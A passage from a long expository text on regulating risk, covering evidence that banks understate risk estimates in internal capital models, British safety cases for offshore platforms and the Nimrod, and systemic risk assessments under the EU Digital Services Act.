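If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed roughly €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. The period included a recession, when a model based on past averages will predict too few defaults. But the same banks' estimates for the waiting portfolios were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards, so the recession cannot be the whole explanation.

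The bias was also larger at banks with more to gain. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year, and so did banks that depended more on income from lending. The larger of these banks, however, underestimated PDs less. Behn and colleagues suggest that larger banks may have had other ways to save capital.

PDs understated actual defaults more for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. This could happen if a loan officer has doubts about a company's management but leaves them out of the data. The approved model then gives a lower PD, although nobody has altered the model. The banks do not seem to have lowered the PDs on their existing loans, because a loan's PD did not change significantly when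 it moved into an approved portfolio.

The winner's curse is a more innocent explanation, but the interest rates are evidence against it. Suppose several banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a company's risk, and the most optimistic one offers the cheapest loan and wins the business. Only the winner's estimate enters the register, so the recorded estimates will be too low on average. This would explain why the problem appeared in new loans. But optimistic banks should also have charged less interest, and borrowers in the approved portfolios paid more, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%. The difference also held between loans to the same company in the same year. The banks seem to have charged for a risk that their capital estimates left out, though the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small share of the loans.

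Another explanation is that supervisors' rules made it hard for banks to correct a model once it had approval. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. In fact, the advanced version gives banks more freedom than the foundation version, and its loans had lower risk weights but higher losses. (The data were too sparse to confirm this with full statistical controls.)

A supervisor can act without deciding between these explanations, because the banks had too little capital under any of them. Comparing capital estimates with interest rates could also work elsewhere in a similar form. For example, a payment firm might tell its supervisor that its agents are low-risk but require large deposits from them in case of fraud. The firm would then have assessed a related risk twice, and the supervisor could ask why the two assessments differ.

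### American banks that share a loan

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together. American regulators collect each bank's own risk estimates for large syndicated loans. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, the paper compared each bank's PD with the median of the banks reporting on it. On average, the most optimistic bank was 25% below the median and the most pessimistic was 69% above it.

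Disagreement alone does not show that any bank is gaming the rules. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large American banks assigned substantially different PDs to shared loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

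Plosser and Santos therefore tested whether a bank's optimism was related to its need for capital. They used the Tier 1 ratio, a bank's core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. When the ratio was one percentage point lower, the bank's PDs were on average 0.07 points lower relative to its peers'. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point. For a typical loan, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight from about 90% to 75%.

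They considered several innocent explanations:

- The low PDs might have caused the low capital ratios. But a lower PD reduces risk-weighted assets and so raises the ratio.
- Banks short of capital might simply be bad at modelling. That would make their estimates less accurate, but not consistently too low.
- Some banks might be more tolerant of risk, and so hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. But the relationship also held within the same bank over time, as its capital rose and fell.
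- Banks with little capital might join only the loans they felt optimistic about. But the relationship was at least as strong among the banks that had arranged the loans, which were less free to pick and choose.

The relationship was also stronger for large loans relative to the bank's portfolio, where a low estimate reduces required capital more, and for private companies, which outsiders know less about. At banks with little capital, PDs explained less of the variation in loan interest rates. As in Germany, this suggests that the people setting the rates used information that was not included in the capital model.

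Plosser and Santos compared banks only with each other and did not check the PDs against later defaults, so the optimistic banks could have been right and the median wrong. Some banks were still on a trial run and did not yet use the estimates to calculate their official capital. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to develop models that would produce favourable results. If German banks did the same while they waited for approval, Behn and colleagues' benchmark was too optimistic, and the true bias was larger than they measured.

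### Risk weights after approval

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) examined whole banks instead of single loans. It followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which gained approval to use internal models of credit risk. After approval, risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. This raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

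Some of the fall was probably legitimate. Regulators had set the formulas so that banks with internal models would need slightly less capital, to compensate for the cost of building the models. Banks may also have moved into safer assets or measured their risks better. But the fall was larger at banks with little capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where one supervisor oversaw many such banks. A general improvement in measurement would not obviously produce that pattern.

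The most worrying evidence comes from banks that later failed. Reported risk rose before failure at banks without internal models, as it should, but fell at weakly capitalised banks that had adopted them. However, annual accounts don't show whether a particular loan had the wrong risk weight, so this study is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving that a given bank manipulated its model.

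### Counting breaches of a daily loss limit

Trading produces evidence much faster than lending does. For its shares, bonds and derivatives, a bank estimates value-at-risk, a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor multiplies a ten-day version of this figure by at least 3 to set the bank's capital requirement. The bank then backtests the daily estimate by counting the days on which its losses exceeded it.

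Over 250 trading days, a correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches on average. It will sometimes have more by bad luck, and has about an 11% chance of five or more. The Basel rules of 1996 therefore sorted banks into three zones, with a multiplier that rises with the number of breaches. The table gives the chance of landing in each zone for a correct model and for one whose limit is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days. Both columns assume that breaches are independent from day to day:

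| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Correct model | Limit too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.0 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.0 | under 0.1% | 3% |

A bank using the faulty model still has a 44% chance of avoiding any penalty. A stricter threshold would catch such banks more often but also penalise more banks with correct models.

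The penalties are also quite mild. If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the faulty model in the table is one that reports value-at-risk about 12% too low. With five breaches, the bank's multiplier rises from 3.0 to 3.4, which almost exactly cancels the saving. Averaged over all possible numbers of breaches, the bank needs about 4% less capital than an honest one, and any penalty comes later. This ignores the cost of dealing with a suspicious supervisor, who can also order the bank to fix the model.

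A bank short of capital today may find such a delay especially valuable. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks have more breaches. They collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed a correct estimate on only one day in a hundred. The number of breaches therefore indicates whether the bank reported its risk correctly, however much risk it took.

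Over all twelve years, the banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to the 0.63 that correct models would produce in 63 trading days. But the average was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A supervisor who looked only at the twelve-year average would have concluded that the models were fine.

When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. This estimate compares each bank with its own average and allows for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues also found that reported value-at-risk responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little capital, which may be how banks kept the reported figure low.

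The main rival explanation is that some banks were less prepared for the financial crisis, so their models failed and they lost capital at the same time, without anyone trying to save capital. Begley and colleagues addressed this by comparing banks just above and just below the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank already in the yellow zone has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality probably does not differ sharply between banks with four breaches and banks with five. But five breaches are slightly stronger evidence of a bad model than four, and breaches tend to cluster in turbulent markets, so the comparison weakens the rival explanation without eliminating it.

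Later evidence is mixed. Sizova found that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to trading models that raised their capital requirements than to ones that lowered them. Yet those models performed worse afterwards. When American regulators changed their rules to capture market risk better, American banks reported lower risk and underestimated it more often.

Supervisors do apply the penalties. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that in 2025 the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital for market risk. This followed a quarter in which the American tariffs announced on 2 April unsettled markets and banks' breaches reached their highest level since 2021.

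### When nothing has happened yet

Backtesting works for trading because every day provides a new test and the event being tested for is fairly common. But a bank that lends to governments or large companies may wait years for a single default.

Suppose n independent trials produce no event. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For the sample of 60 closed alerts discussed earlier, which had no errors, the bound is about 3/60, or 5%.

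Suppose a bank has lent to 300 large companies for ten years and none has defaulted. Those 3,000 company-years put an upper bound of 0.1% a year on the default rate. If the bank reports a PD of 0.03%, its record is consistent with that figure but also with 0.1%, which requires roughly twice as much capital. To support 0.03% with data alone, the bank would need about 10,000 company-years without a default.

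Even this overstates the evidence, because companies do not default independently. A recession can bring down many of them in the same year, so 3,000 company-years from one long boom contain much less information than 3,000 independent trials. A supervisor who finds no defaults has therefore not confirmed the bank's estimate, and the bank can choose from a wide range of figures that the supervisor could not disprove.

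### The European Central Bank's review

Supervisors can also inspect the models directly. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, did this in its Targeted Review of Internal Models from 2016 to 2021. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering models of credit risk, market risk and the risk that a trading partner defaults. They examined the data, the estimates and the banks' own checks on their models.

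The ECB identified more than 5,000 shortcomings. It let banks keep using their models but ordered them to correct the shortcomings, and in many cases imposed higher capital requirements until they did. According to its final report, risk-weighted assets rose by about €275 billion, or 12%, as a result. At the minimum ratio of 8%, that increase requires €22 billion of capital.

If the banks' errors had been random, correcting them should have lowered requirements about as often as it raised them. The large net increase suggests that the errors mostly favoured the banks. But supervisors worry more about too little capital than too much, and they tend to add a margin when the data are poor. The 12% therefore reflects both corrected errors and deliberate caution, and it cannot be used to estimate how much banks manipulated their models.

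Banks had to repair their models and hold capital against the faults as a result of the review, which took five years. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors usually examine one model at a time, so they have much less data than researchers who can compare all banks at once.

### Floors and the end of some models

The Basel Committee's reforms of 2017 limited what banks could gain from low estimates in three ways.

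The first is a minimum, or floor, for each input. Banks may no longer use a PD below 0.05% for a company, up from 0.03%, or a loss given default below 25% for most unsecured loans to companies. Banks must use a loss figure set by regulators for loans to other banks and large companies. But floors only stop extreme estimates. In the German data, the safest group's average reported PD was 0.06%, above the new floor, although about 0.53% of those borrowers defaulted.

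The second is the output floor, which limits the total benefit from internal models. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standardised approach, and must use at least 72.5% of the standardised figure. If the standardised figure is 100, a bank whose models give 60 must use 72.5, while a bank whose models give 80 uses 80.

The output floor works even when nobody can prove that a model is wrong. Once it applies, the bank gains nothing by making its models more optimistic. But it covers the bank as a whole, so a higher figure in one portfolio can offset a very low one in another. Suppose two portfolios each have a standardised figure of 100, and the models give 50 and 95. The total of 145 just meets the floor of 72.5% of 200, so the bank can keep the 50.

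The third is to stop using internal models for operational risk, which means losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and human error. Basel II had let banks estimate the yearly loss they would exceed only once in a thousand years. A bank with ten years of data had almost no evidence for such an estimate. By the 3/n rule, it would need 3,000 years without such a loss to show that the chance was below one in a thousand. The replacement is a standard formula based on the size of the bank's business, and national regulators can include the bank's past losses in it.

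Most of these reforms have applied in the European Union since January 2025. The output floor started at 50%, is 55% in 2026, and will rise to 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some mortgages and unrated companies until the end of 2032. The bank whose models give 60 will therefore be unaffected until 2028, when the floor reaches 65%.

In the United Kingdom, the reforms are due to start on 1 January 2027, with an output floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030. Until the reforms start, British banks with approval can keep using their own models for operational risk.

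The United States already had a stricter kind of floor, under which its largest banks calculate their requirements with both internal models and a standardised approach and must satisfy both. In July 2023, regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, but banks objected strongly and the regulators began redrafting the plan. A final rule may have followed since this was written.

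### One method for everyone, or one for each bank

The argument for uniform methods is that, as with AMLA's common score, results become comparable and no bank can lower its capital requirement by choosing a more favourable model. Supervisors can also check the calculation without hiring mathematicians to challenge those at the bank. Weber's further concern is political: regulators who depend on banks' expertise may come to see the risks as the banks do.

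The studies above support the claim that banks manipulate their risk estimates. They cover different countries and assets and use different designs, but all find lower estimates where capital is scarce. The comparison between the foundation and advanced versions in Germany also suggests, on weaker evidence, that manipulation increases with a bank's freedom to choose its own estimates. The studies do not establish that uniform weights would measure risk better.

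One objection to uniform methods is that they reward hidden risk. If every unrated company has a weight of 100%, a loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a struggling airline need the same capital. The airline pays more interest, so the bank earns a higher return on its capital by lending to it. Basel I had this problem, which is why regulators wanted risk-sensitive models. The German reform did move lending in the intended direction. Banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and more for companies with low PDs, but those were also the PDs that the banks underestimated most.

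The other objection is that an error in a uniform method affects every bank at once. If regulators set the risk weight for mortgage securities too low, all banks have a reason to buy them, and all suffer when their prices fall. Behn and colleagues cite an argument that this happened before the financial crisis, when low weights made mortgage securities a danger to the whole system. If banks had used different models, some might have avoided these securities.

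Separate methods protect the system only if they fail at different times, and in practice internal models are less diverse than this requires. Banks learn from the same recent history and often use similar techniques. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied all had their own trading models, but their average number of breaches still rose to more than twice the expected number during the crisis.

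Evidence is mixed on which approach gives the better warning of trouble. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, an earlier working paper, compared how well two measures predicted bank failure in the 2007–10 crisis, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets and the leverage ratio, which treats all assets alike. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, but the leverage ratio was more reliable when it was high. This is a good reason to require both, since nobody knows in advance whether the risk will be high or low.

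The output floor follows the same logic and also helps outsiders, because the new rules require banks with internal models to publish their modelled and standardised figures side by side. A bank with a modelled figure of 60 and a standardised figure of 100 may have unusually safe loans. If so, it should be able to show low defaults over enough years, including at least one recession, to account for the difference.

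## Writing and judging a safety case in hazardous industries

Supervisors can eventually compare a bank's estimates with the defaults that follow, but an oil company may run a platform for thirty years without a major fire and still not know how likely one was. British regulators of dangerous industries therefore ask firms for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s and has since spread to railways, defence and, according to AmSECT, high-rise housing. Some AI developers have also adopted it.

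### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the gas came from a pump that nobody should have started. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, a safety valve had been removed for checking and a metal disc was in its place. The operators did not know this because of failings in the shift handover and in the permit system for maintenance work.

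Until then, the government had applied one set of rigid rules to all installations and enforced it by inspection, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes. Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and Occidental had been convicted over some of them. But an inspector checking equipment against rules is more likely to notice a corroded pipe than a careless handover. Cullen thought the system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety, according to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990).

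Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under regulations that took effect in 1993, the operator of each installation had to write a safety case and submit it to HSE. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case. This regime is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation and stricter than the one for American meat plants.

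Some fixed rules remained. Wilkinson, who regulated the North Sea for HSE in the 1990s, points out in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that Cullen wanted both kinds of regulation. Wilkinson also explains that fixed rules alone would not have worked because even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment, and many different companies run them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

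The operator must show that it manages health and safety adequately and has reduced the risk to workers from major accidents to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to Wilkinson, judges had interpreted "reasonably practicable" in compensation cases for many years before Parliament made it part of a general duty on employers in the 1970s.

A safety measure counts as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a firm could refuse any measure that cost more than it was worth.

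Suppose a platform has 20 years of use left, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that would kill 20 people. Fireproofing the escape routes would save 15 of them. On average, this prevents 15 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.3 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £600,000. The fireproofing costs £1.5 million, so it fails the ordinary test. But suppose the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only if it exceeds five times the benefit, or £3 million. The operator then has to pay for the fireproofing, though it could refuse if the price were £8 million. (All these figures are invented, including the factor of five.)

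The answer depends heavily on the operator's own estimates. If the operator puts the chance of the fire at 1 in 10,000, the limit drops to £300,000 and the fireproofing is no longer necessary. The teams that assessed the ammonia plant often disagreed by at least that much. An inspector should therefore check the operator's estimate of how often the fire would occur before arguing about the price of the fireproofing.

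ALARP also makes safety cases hard to compare, because an old platform may be much more expensive to improve than a new one. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) lists operators' estimates of the yearly risk of death per person on 13 installations. Even after all planned improvements, the estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 190. The highest was for a small platform that usually had nobody on board, where the operator expected no reduction. Spending there would protect very few people. HSE also found that operators presented their risk figures in different ways, so some of the spread may come from their methods. Acceptance of a case means the operator has done what is reasonable on that platform, but the platform may still be far more dangerous than another with an accepted case.

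### The parts of a safety case

Kelly (2003) describes a safety case as an argument together with its supporting evidence, and observes that the argument is often poorly communicated. He recommends Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links the main claim to smaller claims and each of those to evidence. A table is enough for a short example. Suppose the owner of a drilling rig with 90 people on board has to show that they could escape from a fire:

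| Part | Example | How an inspector tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If gas catches fire on the drill floor, everyone on board can reach a lifeboat | Ask what the claim leaves out, such as fires elsewhere or people who are already injured |
| Argument | The crew needs 15 minutes to reach the boats, and at least one of two escape routes stays passable for 30 | Suppose that all the evidence is true, then look for a way the claim could still be false |
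| Evidence | Records of 12 drills, all finished within 15 minutes; a computer model of the heat along both routes | Read the original records, watch an unannounced drill, run the model with a larger fire |
| Assumptions | Valves cut off the gas within 5 minutes; there are never more than 90 people on board | Find out who checks this and how often, and whether the claim survives if it is wrong |

The argument fails if both routes pass through the same corridor, because one fire could then block both. Successful drills would not reveal this flaw, however many were held.

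The drills are also weaker evidence than they look, because a crew that was too slow 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A drill in daylight without smoke may also reveal little about how the crew would perform in a fire at night. The heat model depends on the assumption about the valves. If they take 20 minutes to close, the fire will be much larger than the one modeled.

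*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that many safety cases leave their assumptions implicit, which makes them easy to lose track of. For example, a manager who later adds 20 people to the crew may not know that the escape plan assumed a crew of 90.

HSE's inspectors raised objections in written Issue Notes. By March 1995, they had issued 13 notes on matters that an operator had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 on matters that might prevent acceptance. One rig owner had to show that people could reach the aft lifeboats in a fire, and agreed to add heat protection along the route. Another owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain after HSE found that it had not shown that the risks were tolerable.

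Most objections had less effect. In a limited sample, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45% led the operator to clarify its case, and the remaining 45% only produced extra information. HSE suggests that the prospect of inspection may have mattered at least as much as the inspection itself, because operators fixed problems before submitting their cases. This is plausible, but HSE could not measure it.

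### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the ministry's own Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The three left two catastrophic fire risks unaddressed, one from a duct that carried hot air from the engines and the other from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight.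 Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified both risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes him blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this have no reason to look for a dangerous duct, so they treat the safety case as paperwork. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry did little to review or challenge what BAE Systems produced.

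Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if no Nimrod had had such a fire in that time, the chance of one somewhere in the fleet could still have been almost 10% a year. The years before a modification also provide no evidence about the risks it introduced.

The review is a serious warning against relying on a safety case merely because one exists. It is weaker evidence against a regime like HSE's, because nobody involved in the Nimrod case had both the independence and the power to refuse it. The ministry wrote part of the case, paid for the rest and was responsible for the aircraft. An independent adviser is a poor substitute for someone with that power if it doesn't ask hard questions.

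### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson objects that making such an argument invites confirmation bias. If a firm asks its engineers to show that a rig is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

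Leveson prefers a prescribed process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson argued that a firm that has to follow set steps does not choose what to tell the regulator, and so cannot leave out the bad news. This is an advantage, but the process only covers hazards that its designers thought of. Engineers still have to interpret what they find at each step, and may do so optimistically.

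Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so much on a regulator who challenges the case. He also points out that prescriptive rules involve a safety claim too, because they assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. Challenge by a regulator requires enough skilled inspectors. It also works better for faults in the document than for hazards missing from it, which inspectors have to find for themselves.

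Others doubt that the format makes much difference. According to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and assessors treat both submissions alike. This is one engineer's experience, and it concerns assessing safety cases more than writing them.

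A more promising reply is to have the writers look for reasons the safety case might be wrong. Squair, also on the mailing list, would have more faith in a safety case that argued why the system was unsafe. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops a method that includes "dialectical examination", in which people search for defeaters, or reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be false.

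On the drilling rig, a second team would try to prove that some of the crew will not reach a lifeboat. They might trace both escape routes on the plans and find the shared corridor. The owner then has to refute the objection with evidence, change the rig, or record the danger as a residual risk and explain why it is acceptable. The inspector can read the list of objections and how the owner resolved each one. If all of them were trivial, or none led to any change, the second team probably wasn't trying very hard. Criticism can become as perfunctory as filling in a form, so it helps if the second team doesn't report to the manager who wants the case accepted.

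Leveson also objects that safety cases come too late, after engineers have made the important decisions. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take confirmation bias seriously but reject the idea that firms only ever write safety cases at the end. Researchers have long recommended writing the case alongside the design, but firms do not always manage this. HSE had received 13 safety cases for new designs by March 1995, and complained that some had arrived too late for its comments to affect the projects much.

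### Does writing the assessment change what firms do?

Researchers at Aberdeen University estimated for HSE that the safety case regulations cost the offshore industry about £1.2–1.4 billion up to the end of 1995. It is harder to tell how much of the change in safety came from the regulations. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to the Cullen report. Companies had also made many engineering changes before the regulations existed, partly because they knew the rules were coming.

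Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so the workers' confidence was not very well informed.

HSE calculated that expected deaths at the 13 installations would fall from 4 a year to 1.19 once the operators had finished their planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. These figures are the operators' own predictions, and HSE selected the 13 cases because they contained enough data. HSE also warns that commercial reasons and other rules probably contributed to the improvements.

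The totals may be too high. HSE appears to have multiplied the risk per person by twice the number on board, to include workers on leave. But it defines that risk as the risk to someone exposed all year, so only the people on board should count. On that basis, the fall in expected deaths would be from about 2 a year to about 0.6, which is still a reduction of about 70%. But anyone who used HSE's totals to decide whether a measure was worth its cost would overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

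Plans can also fail when maintenance is underfunded. Woolfson, a critic of the industry, reported that a government inspection of Piper Bravo, another North Sea platform, found serious maintenance shortfalls. Some of his sources said that 11 important safety valves did not work properly when the platform shut down.

A different planning duty, to write pollution prevention plans, allows a better comparison because only some American states adopted it. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in states with and without this requirement, before and after the laws came in. Releases of toxic chemicals fell more in the states with planning laws, but the difference faded after some years, perhaps because the factories made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them. The comparison rules out nationwide trends as an explanation, which a survey of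 managers cannot do. It still relies on releases that the factories reported themselves, and states that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution.

### The missing evidence on accidents

Factories release chemicals every year, so researchers can measure changes in those releases. Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare for this. Suppose an offshore industry has one such disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of having none in 20 years would be 37% without safety cases and 61% with them. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work.

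Minor injuries are more frequent than major accidents, but Wilkinson warns that they do not correlate with the risk of a major accident. For example, a company can prevent most falls on its stairs and still have a faulty gas valve.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, say the evidence that safety cases are valuable is poor. The main review they cite relied on earlier literature and interviews, and the success stories from large projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Few companies publish their safety cases, and no company will pay to assess the same system twice to compare two methods. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for HSE that found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. But that review, too, collected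 perceived benefits rather than measuring accidents.

The argument against safety cases is no better supported than the argument for them. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. Even if the claim were true, comparing offshore drilling with a safer industry would mostly measure the difference in inherent risk, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulation.

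Habli and colleagues recommend studying the steps by which a safety case is supposed to help, and testing rival explanations. For instance, researchers could follow the engineers on several projects and record when they discovered each hazard, whether they were working on the safety case at the time, and what they changed. If the engineers discovered most hazards during ordinary design work and only described them in the safety case afterwards, the money spent on the safety case might be better spent on design work.

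## Assessing an online platform's systemic risks

A large social network deals with harmful posts every day, whereas an oil company may never have the accident its safety case covers. The network could therefore estimate many of its risks by counting the harmful posts in a random sample. This is harder for outsiders because the platform holds most of the data and decides what to count.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Google Search, Wikipedia and several pornography sites.

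### The duties

Article 34 requires each of these services to assess four categories of risk every year:

- the spread of illegal content, which includes illegal products;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to minors, public health and people's well-being, and gender-based violence.

The platform must consider how its systems contribute to each risk. These systems include recommender systems (the software that decides what users see next), advertising, and content moderation (the removal or restriction of posts). The platform must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

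Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Under Article 37, the platform pays for an independent audit every year. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to report how it will fix them or why it won't. Article 42 requires it to publish the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Platforms made the first assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

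### A listed risk without a definition

In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the risk that an entire system, rather than one part of it, breaks down. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that the DSA gives an open-ended list of systemic risks but does not define the term. The EU's AI Act does define it, but for a different purpose. Presumably a million dangerous toys on a marketplace would be a systemic risk and a single one would not, but the DSA leaves each platform to decide where the line falls.

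Hacker and colleagues also cite the argument that experts from different disciplines can legitimately describe the same risk in incompatible ways. To assess harm to teenagers, a psychologist might measure lost sleep, a lawyer might count breaches of the law, and an engineer might count views of prohibited videos. A platform that reduced those views without affecting anyone's sleep would have lowered its risk only by the engineer's measure.

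The Commission has not prescribed a method for the assessment. It published guidelines on elections in March 2024 and on minors in July 2025, but these mostly concern what platforms should do about the risks. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked at the assessments of eight large social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, shared an approach, and each of the other six had its own.

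Risks to fundamental rights are especially hard to score. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) propose a decision tree for doing so. The assessor divides the platform into subsystems, identifies who depends on each one and which of their rights it affects, and asks whether the interference is justified. The assessor then rates the interference by its severity, duration and reversibility. Interference comes in degrees, whereas whether a right has been violated is a yes-or-no legal question, and a platform that only asks itself that question will nearly always answer no. The researchers developed the tool in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts. Such workshops can improve a design but cannot show that two platforms using it would reach comparable ratings.

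### What the first reports measured

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, compared 19 of the first reports under the DSA, looking at how platforms and auditors chose their samples, over what period, and how much they explained. For 10 of the 15 platforms or groups of platforms in their table, they could not tell from the risk assessment how the company drew its samples. The others varied a good deal, as these examples show:

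| Platform | What it checks | How often | What its report leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | Random samples of content, with a stated margin of error | Daily | How it deals with emerging risks |
| YouTube | Samples of videos, which people review for violations | Periodically | Sample size, and the types and lengths of video |
| LinkedIn | Accounts and content, to test its automated moderation | Weekly or monthly | Sample size and margin of error |
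| TikTok | Top-rated videos and important events during elections | Around the event | Risks outside those events |
| Facebook and Instagram | "Continuous testing" | Continuously | What the testing consists of |

These judgements concern only what the companies disclosed. Meta may have excellent sampling that it did not describe, but a reader cannot give it credit for that.

Even two well-described samples may measure different things. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples taken before moderation from samples taken afterwards. In risk assessment terms, the first meas
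inherent risk and the second measure residual risk. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules, and moderators remove 9,000 of those before anyone sees them. The violation rate would be 1% in a sample taken before moderation and about 0.1% in one taken afterwards. If one platform published the first figure and an identical platform published the second, the first platform would look ten times as dangerous.

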